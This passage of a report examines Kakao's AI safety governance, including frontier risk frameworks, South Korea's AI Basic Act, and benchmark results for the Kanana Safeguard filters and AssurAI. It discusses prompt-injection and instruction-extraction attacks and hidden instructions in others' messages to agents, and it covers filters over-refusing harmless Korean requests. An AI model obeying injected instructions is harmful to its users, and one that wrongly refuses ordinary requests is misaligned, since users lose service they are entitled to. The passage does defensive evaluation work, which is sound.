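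Naver published its own framework in June 2024, and it is more specific than Kakao's in some respects. Naver (2024) names loss of control as a risk and defines it as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver plans to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. For misuse, it considers a system's purpose and the system's need for safeguards. If a special-purpose system, such as one that could help make biochemical weapons, also has a high need for safeguards, Naver's rule is not to deploy it. Naver's board or the board's risk management committee makes the final decision, whereas at Kakao the chief executive does.

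Naver's rules are also vague in places. Naver doesn't specify which measure of performance must rise sixfold, though it suggests training compute as an indicator, and it gives no test result that would count as a warning of lost control. Still, Naver's fixed date for the next assessment is easier to check than Kakao's general promise to keep monitoring.

### The two Seoul agreements

Part of the difference may come from what each company signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Kakao and 13 other companies, including Naver, Google and OpenAI, joined the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). They promised to set up internal risk management, respond to safety incidents and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. Much of the pledge's wording is loose, with phrases such as "where appropriate".

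A day earlier, the British and South Korean governments had announced a stricter agreement, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, define thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they chose them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The 16 original signatories included Naver and Samsung Electronics but not Kakao.

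The signatories of the business pledge agreed to work "in line with" the frontier commitments. That gives Kakao a reason to follow the spirit of those commitments, but it is much weaker than a promise to publish thresholds.

### Does a smaller developer need less?

Kakao has a reasonable defence. The frontier commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Kanana is not that capable. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download a stronger model from another developer, so withholding Kanana would prevent little harm. Tests for the most extreme dangers also require specialists, and a company with limited staff may do more good by testing for fraud, self-harm and leaks of personal data in Korean.

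The argument is convincing for thresholds on weapons and advanced hacking, at least while Kanana stays well behind the leading models. It is weaker for Kakao's products, whose risks come largely from the number of people who use KakaoTalk, the private messages in it and the actions that agents can take there. A small model that sends money to the wrong person does the same damage as a large one. Kakao doesn't need expertise in weapons to set limits for these cases, such as the rate of mistaken payments at which it would suspend an agent.

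### What the AI Basic Act adds

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for the largest models, and further duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

The AI Basic Act's transparency duties most clearly affect Kakao. Whatever the size of its models, Kakao must tell people when a service uses generative AI and label what the AI produces. Companies with high-impact systems must also have a plan to protect users, let humans intervene and document their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A restaurant assistant probably wouldn't count as high-impact, but the Act's list includes loan screening, which is more relevant to Kakao's bank.

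The safety duties for large models start at 10²⁶ operations of total training compute. Above that threshold, a developer has to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. Cooley takes the figure from the draft of the decree that accompanies the Act. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the science ministry had decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted.

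Kanana is far below it, with Flag at about 0.5% of the threshold. Kakao could train even its 155B model, with 17 billion parameters in use, on 900 trillion tokens and still fall short:

6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 900 × 10¹² ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 100 times the training text it had probably used by January 2026. These safety duties are therefore unlikely to apply to a Kanana model soon, and the most far-reaching part of Kakao ASI remains voluntary.

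The government has also given companies time to adjust. Fines of up to 30 million won per violation won't begin until 22 January 2027, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, but the ministry can already inspect companies, order corrections and suspend dangerous services. Those powers matter more to Kakao than the fines, because at its profit rate in the third quarter of 2026, it earns 30 million won in about 15 minutes.

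### The 2026 advisory panel

Kakao cited the Act and the spread of AI agents when it announced an outside advisory panel in July 2026. The panel has seven members with expertise in safety, ethics, law, children's rights and international policy. It held a preparatory meeting in June and its first regular meeting on 29 July. Kakao promised to reflect the panel's advice in its internal policies and to publish information about its activities.

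The best-known member is Kim Myung-ju, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body that researches and evaluates AI risks. Kim can tell Kakao how its methods compare with those of other developers. But the institute already works closely with Kakao, which had a seat on the committee that prepared the institute's launch and joined 23 other organisations in a research agreement with it in November 2024. In Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, Kim described plans to build a risk management system with Kakao, Naver and LG AI Research. This cooperation is useful, but if the institute ever has to judge a Kakao model, its director will have advised Kakao.

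Another member, the ethicist Byun Soon-yong, helped Kakao write its tenth principle. He knows the rules well but would be reviewing some of his own work.

The panel can advise, but Kakao hasn't said whether it can see test results on demand or delay a release. The panel would be a stronger check if Kakao published its recommendations in full and said which ones the company rejected.

### The Open Chat leak

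Kakao's record with older rules gives some indication of whether it will keep its promises. KakaoTalk's Open Chat lets strangers talk without exchanging phone numbers. In 2023 journalists reported that people were trading the personal information of its users. Asia Economy's *Kakao Fined 15.1 Billion KRW for Personal Information Leak* reported that South Korea's privacy regulator found Kakao had left the temporary IDs in some chat rooms unencrypted. Hackers linked these IDs to users' permanent member numbers and used KakaoTalk's function for adding contacts to find the users' names and phone numbers.

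The regulator confirmed that hackers had accessed the data of at least 65,710 people. According to Daum's *Kakao fined $11.1 million for 2023 data breach*, the regulator also found that developers had discussed the methods online beforehand, and that Kakao hadn't acted and had failed to report the leak promptly. On 22 May 2024, the same day Kakao joined the Seoul pledge, the regulator decided to fine it 15.1 billion won, about 500 times the maximum fine for violating the AI Basic Act.

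Kakao objected that the member numbers and temporary IDs contained no personal information. The Seoul Administrative Court rejected its challenge on 15 January 2026, Asia Economy reported, and Kakao appealed within days. It has argued at the Seoul High Court that the hackers assembled the information outside its systems and that no leak took place, according to MLex.

Kakao's argument has some technical basis, since an ID number alone doesn't reveal a name. But people used Open Chat because they expected to remain anonymous, and Kakao's systems made it possible to identify them. Although the case didn't involve a language model, it concerned the privacy clause that Kakao had added to its charter in May 2022. The clause helped little because nobody acted on a weakness that outsiders were already discussing.

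In June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court also ruled against Kakao Pay, another company in the group, upholding its fine in the Alipay case (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*).

### The taxi dispatch algorithm

The case against Kakao Mobility, which runs the group's taxi app, concerns the charter's promises about manipulation and explanation. In February 2023 the Fair Trade Commission found that the company had secretly favoured drivers in its franchise, Kakao T Blue, since 2019. The commission said the algorithm gave those drivers priority and sent less profitable trips of under a kilometre to others, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). The commission fined the company 27.1 billion won.

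Kakao Mobility replied that it considered how often drivers accepted requests because this helped passengers find a taxi. Asia Economy's *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment"* reported that the company also called the algorithm an important trade secret. The charter's exception for competitiveness matters in cases like this, because a driver who suspects unfair treatment needs the details of the algorithm that the company has most reason to withhold.

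The Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the corrective order on 22 May 2025, finding it hard to conclude that Kakao Mobility had discriminated. The commission appealed to the Supreme Court the following month (Lee, 2025, *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*). Given the High Court's decision, the case can't be used as proof that Kakao broke its promise not to manipulate algorithms. But drivers couldn't check the algorithm themselves, so it took an investigation and a lawsuit to examine the claim.

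Kakao Mobility adopted the charter and the group's AI guidelines as its own principles in 2024. That year it also began to change how it assigns ordinary taxi requests. Previously, if a suitable driver was nearby, the first request went only to the driver its AI recommended. Under the new system, the request goes simultaneously to the recommended driver and the driver who can arrive soonest. Kakao's ethics report attributes the change to repeated demands from taxi operators' associations.

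## How does Kakao filter and test its AI, and what do the results show?

Kakao built three guardrail models, called Kanana Safeguard, and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence in May 2025 (Kakao, 2025). A guardrail model is a separate model that labels a user's request or an AI's answer as safe or unsafe.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Korean how to steal a friend's belongings secretly, an example from Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*. A service that uses the main Safeguard model would handle the request like this:

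1. The service places the request inside a fixed instruction. TensorBlock's *kakaocorp/kanana-safeguard-8b*, a converted copy of the model, includes the wording, which tells the model to classify the conversation and respond only with a code from a list.
2. The guardrail model predicts the next token, as any language model does. Kakao trained it so that this token is a verdict. Here it means "unsafe, category S4", and S4 stands for crime.
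3. The service decides what to do with the verdict. It can block the request, show a warning or let the chatbot answer.
4. If the chatbot answers, the guardrail model reads the request and the answer together. Advice on hiding the item in a bag is unsafe, while a refusal or an explanation that theft is illegal is safe.

Each verdict would normally take several tokens to write, but Kakao made each one a single token, so the model needs only one prediction. The saving matters because a fully checked exchange involves three model runs: one to check the request, one to write the answer and one to check the answer.

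The drawback is that the service gets no reason for the verdict. According to Mozilla.ai's *Kanana Safeguard*, the documentation for a software library that runs such filters, the library also returns no probability with the code. A service using it therefore can't tell a near-certain verdict from a borderline one.

### Why there are three models

| Model | Parameters | What it reads | What it looks for |
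|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | 8B | Requests and AI answers | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
| Safeguard-Siren | 8B | Requests | Adult-only material, professional advice, personal information, intellectual property |
| Safeguard-Prompt | 2.1B | Requests | Attempts to override or extract the AI's instructions |

Kakao split the work because detecting sexual content has little in common with detecting manipulation, and a single model might do both worse. The models also need different information. If a user asks whether soju, a Korean spirit, will disinfect a cut hand, it is clear from the question alone that a wrong answer could hurt someone, but the harm in a question about secretly photographing an exam paper depends largely on the answer. Kakao also wanted to limit costs, so it used a smaller model where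 it thought the task was simpler.

Siren flags the soju question as a request for professional advice. A service can still respond, and a sensible one would answer with a warning or suggest a pharmacist.

Kakao made most of the training data itself because it found little Korean data. Professional labellers created examples, and engineers varied them, partly by adding noise to the text. Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary from a company that hosts open-weight models, notes that the data included safe answers to harmful questions. These examples teach the model not to flag a refusal just because the question was harmful.

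Safeguard-Prompt was harder to train because the public examples of attacks were in foreign languages such as English and Chinese. Kakao used a language model to translate them, but the attacks disrupted the model. The team switched to conventional machine translation, then used a language model to find examples whose meaning had changed, and retranslated or deleted those. Specialists wrote some of the missing types of attack, and a language model generated others.

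At launch, Kakao tuned Safeguard-Prompt to avoid false alarms, accepting that the model would miss more attacks. It considered blocking an ordinary request worse than missing an attack, because it expected the main model to catch any harmful answer afterwards. This is reasonable for a chatbot that only produces text, but it protects an AI agent less well. A manipulated agent could send a polite message to the wrong person, and that message would not fall into any of the main model's seven categories.

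### What an F1 score of 0.946 means

According to Featherless AI, the main model scored 0.946 on Kakao's internal Korean test, beating Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. On Siren's test, Siren scored 0.926, GPT-4o 0.862, Llama Guard 3 0.692 and ShieldGemma 0.652, according to Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*. Some of Siren's categories follow Korean law, which the foreign filters weren't designed around, so Siren's lead may partly reflect different definitions of risk.

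These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the filter flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Very different filters can have the same F1. Imagine a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 898 | 1,000 |
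| Harmless requests flagged | 0 | 114 |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.898 |
| Recall | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

Kakao's score of 0.946 is consistent with either filter, but the two would perform very differently in a real service, where most requests are harmless. If 1% of a million requests are harmful, Filter A misses about 1,000 harmful requests and blocks no harmless ones, while Filter B catches every harmful request but wrongly blocks about 113,000 harmless ones.

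Kakao acknowledges that the model's "safe" label means only that the text falls outside the listed categories, and that the model does not take earlier turns into account. A user could therefore spread a harmful request over several questions that each look innocent.

Kakao has a separate language model that helps moderate what users post, rather than what they say to an AI. This may be the in-house filter that Kakao's 2024 ethics report describes as using context. That description doesn't fit Kanana Safeguard well, because Safeguard checks one exchange at a time.

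### Outside tests and the "drug gimbap" problem

Three Korean developers have tested Kanana Safeguard against their own filters. The IT company Samsung SDS did so in *SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the telecom company KT in K-intelligence's *Content Binary Guard*, and MarkrAI in *ksafeguard-8b*, the model card for a filter built on Kakao's Kanana 1.5 8B.

| Korean test (F1) | Kanana Safeguard 8B | Tester's own filter | Meta's Llama Guard |
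|---|---|---|---|
| KT's private set | 0.935 | 0.984 | 0.821 |
| Samsung SDS's private set | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.827 |
| Kor Ethical QA, a public set | 0.802 | 0.978 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix requests, translated | 0.804 | 0.954 | 0.767 |
| K-OverRefusal | 0.745 | 0.917 | 0.742 |

Samsung SDS used Llama Guard 4, and the others used Llama Guard 3. Every tester's own filter ranked first, as one would expect when a developer chooses the test. The comparison with Llama Guard is more informative because none of the testers made it. Kanana Safeguard beat Llama Guard on four of the five tests, though only narrowly on K-OverRefusal. Kakao's claim to be better than leading foreign filters in Korean therefore has some outside support, but no outside score reached 0.946.

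MarkrAI's K-OverRefusal tests whether filters wrongly block harmless requests. Korean has many phrases that sound alarming when taken literally, such as "drug gimbap", a rice roll so tasty that people can't stop eating it, and "killer smile", a charming smile. MarkrAI blames such errors on training filters with translated English. That can't fully explain Kanana Safeguard's errors, because Kakao made most of the filter's data in Korean.

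MarkrAI's filter wrongly flagged 12.4% of the harmless requests. The next best, an American filter called WildGuard, flagged 31.4%, so Kanana Safeguard must have flagged at least that share. MarkrAI's result also shows the value of Kakao's open releases, since an outside team used a Kakao model to work on a weakness in Kakao's filter.

KT's figures for Kor Ethical QA suggest a similar problem. KT reported a balanced error (the average of the false-alarm and miss rates) of 24.46% for Kanana Safeguard. If half the answers in the set are harmful, this error and the F1 score together imply that the filter caught 99% of the harmful answers but flagged about 48% of the harmless ones. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 flagged almost no harmless answers but missed 29% of the harmful ones.

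KT also tested the filters on unfinished answers, because many chatbots display text as they generate it. Its software checked each answer every 100 characters and stopped the first time the filter labeled the text unsafe. Kanana Safeguard's F1 fell from 0.935 to 0.904 on KT's private set and from 0.802 to 0.739 on Kor Ethical QA. Repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm, and an unfinished sentence can seem more harmful than the complete one.

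The filter is weaker in English, which was not Kakao's priority. Lee and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.76 on five English datasets, compared with 0.83 for Samsung SDS's filter, 0.79 for one from Alibaba and 0.62 for Llama Guard 4. Mozilla.ai found that Kanana Safeguard wrongly flagged 49.2% of harmless requests in the XSTest test and 59.3% in OR-Bench. Both tests contain requests chosen because they sound dangerous, so the rate in ordinary conversation should be much lower.

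One remedy is to use Kanana Safeguard only as a first check. *LLM 기반 아동 동화 생성에서 서사적 맥락을 활용한 2단계 안전성 평가 시스템* (박, 박 and 장, 2026), a student project at Korea University, takes this approach to fairy tales written by AI. Kanana Safeguard screens the story, and a second model then judges the context, since a fairy tale can include a poisoned apple without encouraging poisoning.

### AssurAI, a test that Kakao helped build

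Kakao uses AssurAI to measure how a chatbot itself behaves. It built this Korean safety test with the university KAIST, the standards body TTA and other partners. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes 11,480 items, of which 9,560 are for text and the rest for images, video and audio.

The items cover 35 risks. The team adapted 30 from AIR 2024, an American-led classification, and five from a review by the research group MIT FutureTech. The risks include weapons, child abuse, fraud, election interference and over-reliance on AI. The last matches the tenth principle in Kakao's own rules. Coverage is uneven, with 1,000 items on discriminatory activities and 900 on privacy violations, because the team wanted many scenarios for those two.

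Researchers in five laboratories wrote the first 10% of the items by hand. Workers recruited by the data company Selectstar then wrote the rest, using those items as models. Three people labelled each item independently, and specialists checked for errors and bias. Some items are plain questions, some ask the AI to play a role, and 980 are conversations that move gradually towards a risky subject. These conversations would be hard for Kanana Safeguard to recognise without the earlier turns.

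In the trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the text answers from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). The average scores were 3.90 for LG's EXAONE 3.5, 3.87 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 3.79 for Mistral's model and 3.30 for Meta's Llama 3.1. Lim and colleagues suggested that Llama scored lower because it tended to reason about the context instead of refusing outright. If so, AssurAI may score refusals higher, and a model could improve its score by becoming less useful. The "drug gimbap" problem is a good reason to publish the results of a wrongful-refusal test next to each AssurAI score.

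Kakao announced AssurAI results for two small Kanana-2 models on 18 August 2026, three weeks after it released them. Kim (2026), in *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment*, reported these overall scores:

| Size group | Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kakao ran the test on its own evaluation platform and again used an AI judge. It may have derived the score of 0.70 from the five-point scale, in which case many slightly risky answers could produce the same average as a few very bad ones. The score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of the answers were dangerous.

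The lead over Qwen is large enough to take seriously. The lead over Gemma at 1.3B is only 0.02, and a different judge could plausibly reverse it. Kakao had an advantage over both rivals because it tried out the items on commercial models while the team was still revising them, and Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads its AI Safety team, co-wrote the paper. This doesn't show that Kakao trained Kanana to do well on the test, but an outside laboratory should repeat the comparison.

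### The government's test and the larger models

There has been one outside evaluation of a larger Kanana model. In December 2025 the science ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety tests, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The state's AI Safety Institute and TTA took part in the evaluation. This is better evidence than Kakao's own announcement, but TTA had helped build AssurAI, and both foreign models were more than a year old.

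The institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), but had published only Kanana's result. It had tested none of the 42 before release, and South Korea had no legal channel for it to receive unreleased models.

Kakao plans to test every model before releasing it to the public, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. The August scores can't replace tests of the 30B and 155B models. A larger model can give more useful help with a harmful request, and one that reasons at length or uses tools can fail in ways that a small chatbot can't.

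### Karlo's watermark

Kakao added an invisible watermark to pictures from its image generator, Karlo. Software can detect the watermark, which helps to establish where a picture came from.

In August 2024 South Korean media exposed Telegram groups in which people shared fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and other women they knew. Karlo's watermark could do little about this, because it doesn't prevent anyone from making an image and abusers can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

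### What Kakao's agents may read and do

Kakao already faced the question of what an AI should remember from a chat with its Kanana app, announced in 2024. It designed one companion, Nana, to help an individual across conversations and another, Kana, to stay within a single group. Kakao's newer services also take actions.

PlayMCP is a platform where developers can register tools for AI agents. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. What an agent can read or do through PlayMCP depends on the tool and the access the user grants. An outside developer who runs a tool receives whatever the agent sends to it.

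Kanana Space, the assistant due for a closed trial in December 2026, works inside KakaoTalk. A user opens it by swiping with two fingers, then speaks or types. It can search conversations, organise unread messages, manage a calendar and change settings, according to *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface* (Lee, 2026). *카톡에 "업무 메시지 정리해줘" 요청하니 라이언이 "11시까지 회신해야"⋯12월 시범 운영* (정, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asked for a summary of work messages and the assistant reported that one group wanted a reply by 11 o'clock.

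Later versions are meant to handle orders, gifts, bookings and money transfers. For example, 정 reported that if a user asks for bottled water, the assistant would choose the brand they bought before, apply a coupon and prepare the payment.

Kakao's main published safeguard for Kanana Space is user confirmation. Kim Dae-nyeon, the head of design, said that users must check and approve important actions such as sending a message or making a payment. This should prevent many serious mistakes if people read what they approve, but they may check less carefully after confirming many correct orders.

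Asking the user to confirm offers less protection when the assistant is reading messages. To find the work messages, it has to read chats that include what other people wrote. If it leaves a deadline out of the summary, the user has nothing to reject. Safeguard-Prompt may not stop instructions hidden in a stranger's message either, because Kakao describes it as a check on what the user types.

Kanvas runs on a personal computer and lets people build teams of agents. The user describes a job, and Kanvas connects the tools needed for it. The agents keep a memory on the computer and can repeat tasks on a schedule. Kakao planned a small closed trial by the end of 2026 at the earliest and is working on a way for users to share their agents.

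Each agent in Kanvas gets its own browser, which keeps its access information separate from other agents', so an agent that compares prices shouldn't be able to use the login of one that reads email. Chung Shin-a, the chief executive, said the separation also limits agents to what the user has authorised. But separate browsers can't prevent an agent from making a mistake on a site it is allowed to use. Scheduled tasks add to the risk because the user may be asleep when they run, although Kakao says users will confirm important steps.

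Kakao is also developing Project Mosaic, a system that manages what agents remember and is meant to give each agent only the information it needs. For example, chief technology officer Song Jae-ha said that if someone buys children's shoes as a present, the AI shouldn't conclude that the buyer likes them (정, 2026, *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"⋯'말하면 척척' 카톡 AI 비서 12월 시범 운영*). Mosaic therefore stores facts separately from interpretations and records the source and time of each, which should make errors easier to trace and correct.

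Song described the checks that would keep agents within a user's consent as future work. In August Kakao also said it intended to extend its safety tests to agents. AssurAI rates a model's responses, so a test for Kanana Space or Kanvas would need to measure other things, such as how often an agent pays the wrong person or follows a stranger's instruction, and how often users notice such mistakes before approving them.
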